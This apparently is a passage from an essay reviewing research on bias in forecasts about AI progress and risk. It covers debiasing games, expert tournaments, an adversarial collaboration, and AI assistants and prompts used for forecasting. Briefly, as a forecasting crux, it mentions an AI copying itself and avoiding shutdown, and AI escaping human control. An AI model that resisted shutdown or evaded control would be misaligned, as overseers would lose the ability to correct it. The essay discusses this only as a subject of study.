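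The games reduced participants' scores on tests of these biases by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times. If an untrained person gave the biased answer to half the questions, a 24% reduction would lower that share to 38%.

These tests resembled the training, so they may show only that people had learned to recognise a certain kind of question. Sellier et al. (2019) looked for an effect outside the laboratory by having graduate students solve a business case that did not mention bias. Students who had already played a game made better decisions than those who had not yet played, apparently because they were less inclined to look only for evidence for their first idea. Sellier and colleagues attributed the games' large effects to personal feedback and practice with several kinds of problem.

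Players learn within minutes that an answer was biased, but people who make long-range forecasts about AI get no such feedback. Neither game trained people to resist the availability heuristic, and neither trial scored forecasts about AI.

### Debates about AI risk

In a debate, people can hear an opposite story that they might not have thought of themselves from someone who believes it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested this on a large scale. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants worked first alone and then in teams, which eventually included both superforecasters and specialists.

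Months of discussion did little to bring the AI specialists' and superforecasters' estimates closer. At the end, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He also wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. If he is right, these forecasters were also relying on a remembered story.

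The tournament may have introduced a bias of its own. Its background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. Some specialists may have stayed close to that number, although the superforecasters did not.

### A longer argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, in which people who disagreed strongly worked together to find out why. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

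| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nine superforecasters and two specialists | Eleven specialists |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate after | 0.12% | 20% |

The concerned group began with an estimate 250 times as high as the skeptics' and ended with one about 170 times as high. The debate may have caused little of even this modest change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The study also had no control group that gave two estimates without debating in between.

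Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone did not explain their disagreement. Both sides also expected powerful AI to arrive. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. But their estimates of the chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%.

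The two groups disagreed partly over which past events to use as a guide. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on their continents. Forecasting courses advise people to begin with a base rate, but both groups could claim to have done so. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

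The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. To show how much such a question could matter, the institute gives the example of a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and sees a 20% chance that the answer will be reassuring. A reassuring answer would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, or 25%. It has to equal the current estimate, because someone who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already.

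One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar research group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points. More discussion of near-term AI progress would therefore probably not have produced agreement.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), a study of the limits of this method. The study did not test whether stories caused the disagreement. The institute lists this among its questions for future research, and suggests identifying the different stories that people within each group believe and checking whether those stories affect their forecasts.

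Agreement would not have shown that the debate worked, either. If the concerned group had persuaded the skeptics to accept 20%, and the real chance is 1%, the skeptics would have replaced a better estimate with a much worse one. A debate that changes neither side's estimate can still be useful if it reveals which future events would prove one of them wrong.

### Help from a language model

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI assistant improves people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 members of the public forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as an exchange rate and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Some used a GPT-4 Turbo assistant that was told to reason like a superforecaster. Others used the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group used an older, weaker model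 that would not give forecasts.

The table shows the average error in units that make the six questions comparable. Lower numbers are better.

| Assistant | All six questions | Without the Bitcoin question | Number of AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Told to reason like a superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Told to be biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

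Both versions of the newer model helped. One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, had an unusually large influence on the results, and without it the superforecasting version did better than the biased one. But even the biased version reduced error by 29% compared with the control group. The benefit therefore can't have come mainly from correcting the neglect of base rates, since the biased version encouraged that neglect.

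*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the trial does not show why accuracy improved. The assistants may simply have given people a rough idea of how large the answer should be. Most people have no idea how many commercial flights operate on a given day, and some participants' answers were wildly wrong. Even a biased guess would help them if it were reasonably informed. AI researchers answering questions about their own field would probably gain less.

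The one question about AI asked how many AI papers would appear on a preprint site in December 2023, not what AI would be able to do. When the experimenters put this question directly to the assistants, the superforecasting version's answer was 55% too low and the biased version's was more than four times the true number. People using either version still made smaller errors on average than the control group. Some of them must have adjusted what the assistant told them, or the control group's guesses must have been very poor.

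How people use an AI assistant may matter more than how good it is. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 77 people in California forecast economic, business and international events. Ming sorted those who had an AI assistant into three groups by how they had worked with it.

| How people made their forecasts | People | Average Brier score |
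|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Questioned the AI and reasoned back and forth | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 0.055 |

People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to support their reasoning rather than to challenge it. This resembles explaining only one outcome, except that the AI supplies the explanation.

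The groups were very small, though, and people chose their own way of working, so those who questioned the AI may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility. Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers, and almost all of them disliked using it. Nine of them (30%) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with nine of the 42 who had ordinary assistants (21%).

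A better test would randomly assign people to an assistant that supports their first guess or one that argues against it. If the participants were AI researchers answering questions about AI, it would test whether considering the opposite works for the people and subject that matter here.

### Telling a model to avoid a bias

Language models also make forecasts, and their instructions are easy to change. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tried 38 sets of instructions on four models and 100 questions whose answers the models could not have known. The table shows how some of these instructions changed the Brier score compared with a plain request for a forecast. A negative change is an improvement. The models' average scores were between about 0.21 and 0.23.

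| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start with the base rate | −0.011 |
| Imagine that the forecast failed and explain why | −0.008 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Warnings about overconfidence and anchoring had no effect. Lord and colleagues similarly found that asking people to be unbiased is less effective than giving them something specific to consider. Instructions about frequencies and base rates seemed to help slightly, but neither improvement was statistically significant after a correction for the number of instructions tested. The models' forecasts were clearly worse when they were told to use Bayesian reasoning. They were also more extreme, and extreme forecasts produce larger errors when they are wrong. The models date from 2024, and newer ones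 may respond differently.

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested whether models lean towards good or bad outcomes. They asked separately for the probability that something would succeed and the probability that it would fail, which should add up to 100%. If a model gives a project a 60% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, its answer about failure implies only a 50% chance of success, so it has an optimistic bias of 10 points. Fourteen of the 16 models were optimistic and two were pessimistic.

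Adding a single sentence changed the estimates much more than that. A favourable sentence raised them by 13 to 15 percentage points, and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between the two was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

But the added sentences contained relevant information. In one example, the founder of a company either had ten years of experience in the industry or had never worked at a start-up. Experience is relevant to whether a company succeeds, so even a sensible forecaster would change their estimate. A test of the effect of a story alone would need to add a sentence that makes the scenario more vivid without making success more or less likely, such as a description of the view from the founder's office.

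Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they counted as about a third of its bias. The bias disappeared in all the models when the scenario stated the base rate, but then the models only had to repeat a number they had just read. Since the scenarios were invented and had no real outcomes, the study can't show whether the warning made GPT-5.4 more accurate.

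### AI forecasters and forecasts about AI

The best AI forecasting systems now match top human forecasters on standard questions, so a researcher who distrusts their own judgement could use one instead. Combining several systems can help further, because they make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that discussion improves accuracy between different models but not between copies of the same model. Giving each model different evidence also makes it less likely to copy the others.

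Progress in AI is an exception to this good record. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. For example, in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters of both kinds gave AI only about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before it solved one.

Models may have learned to start from past events and predict small changes, which works for most questions but not for a technology improving quickly. Telling a model to assume fast progress is not a good remedy, because the model tends to raise all its forecasts about AI without working out what would follow from that progress. Averaging several models' forecasts would not help if they all make the same mistake.

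### Remedies proposed for AI safety

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews biases that could affect AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers, and suggests ways to reduce them. It includes no trial of its own, and most of its evidence comes from other fields.

Roy-Stang and Davies's main advice on the availability heuristic is to think of more options than the first ones that come to mind. For example, a company could require its developers to write down several possible risks before choosing which to work on. The experiments on explaining a second outcome give this some support, but they measured probability estimates, while Roy-Stang and Davies are mostly concerned with choosing what to do. A longer list is clearly useful if it contains a danger that no one had noticed. Its value for estimating probabilities is less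 clear, because it can make every danger on it seem more likely.

They also recommend reminders, such as a warning that information may be misleading. Studies of misinformation support this, but people reminded to check whether a news story is true can do so at once, while nobody can yet check whether AI will escape human control in 2040. Warnings affect language models only weakly, which is another reason for doubt, though people may respond differently.

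For base rates, Roy-Stang and Davies suggest graphs, and tools that let people repeatedly sample possible outcomes. A policymaker might press a button 100 times and see a disaster three times, which could make a 3% risk easier to understand. Experiments have found that such methods improve judgements when the correct probabilities are known. The probabilities of AI catastrophes are unknown, so the tool would have to sample from someone's estimate. It could help people understand that estimate but would not correct it, and it might make a guess look like data.

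Their suggestion to present options to each reader in a different random order is easier to defend. Across a whole group, it stops any option from getting extra attention because it always comes first or last, even if each reader is still influenced by the order they see. AI Impacts already does something similar with the wording of its questions.

### What a trial with AI researchers would need

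Each existing study has a different limitation. The language-model trial scored a forecast related to AI, but its participants were members of the public. The adversarial collaboration included AI specialists, but its main question will not have an answer for decades. The 2022 tournament scored specialists' forecasts of AI progress, but it had no untrained comparison group because everyone went through the same process.

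A trial could randomly assign AI researchers to an hour of probability training, to explaining a second outcome, or to neither, and score their forecasts a year later. If untrained researchers average a Brier score of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between individuals, the trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. The AI Impacts surveys reach far more researchers than this trial would need.

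Choosing the questions would be harder because many measures of AI progress rise together, so 30 questions about test scores might amount to little more than one question about how fast models improve. Any method that raised forecasts would appear to work in a year of unexpectedly fast progress and to fail in a slow one. The trial would need to run for several years and include questions about regulation, public opinion and accidents as well as test scores. Some questions should also cover events that would make a good story but have rarely happened, because remembered stories are most likely to distort those forecasts.
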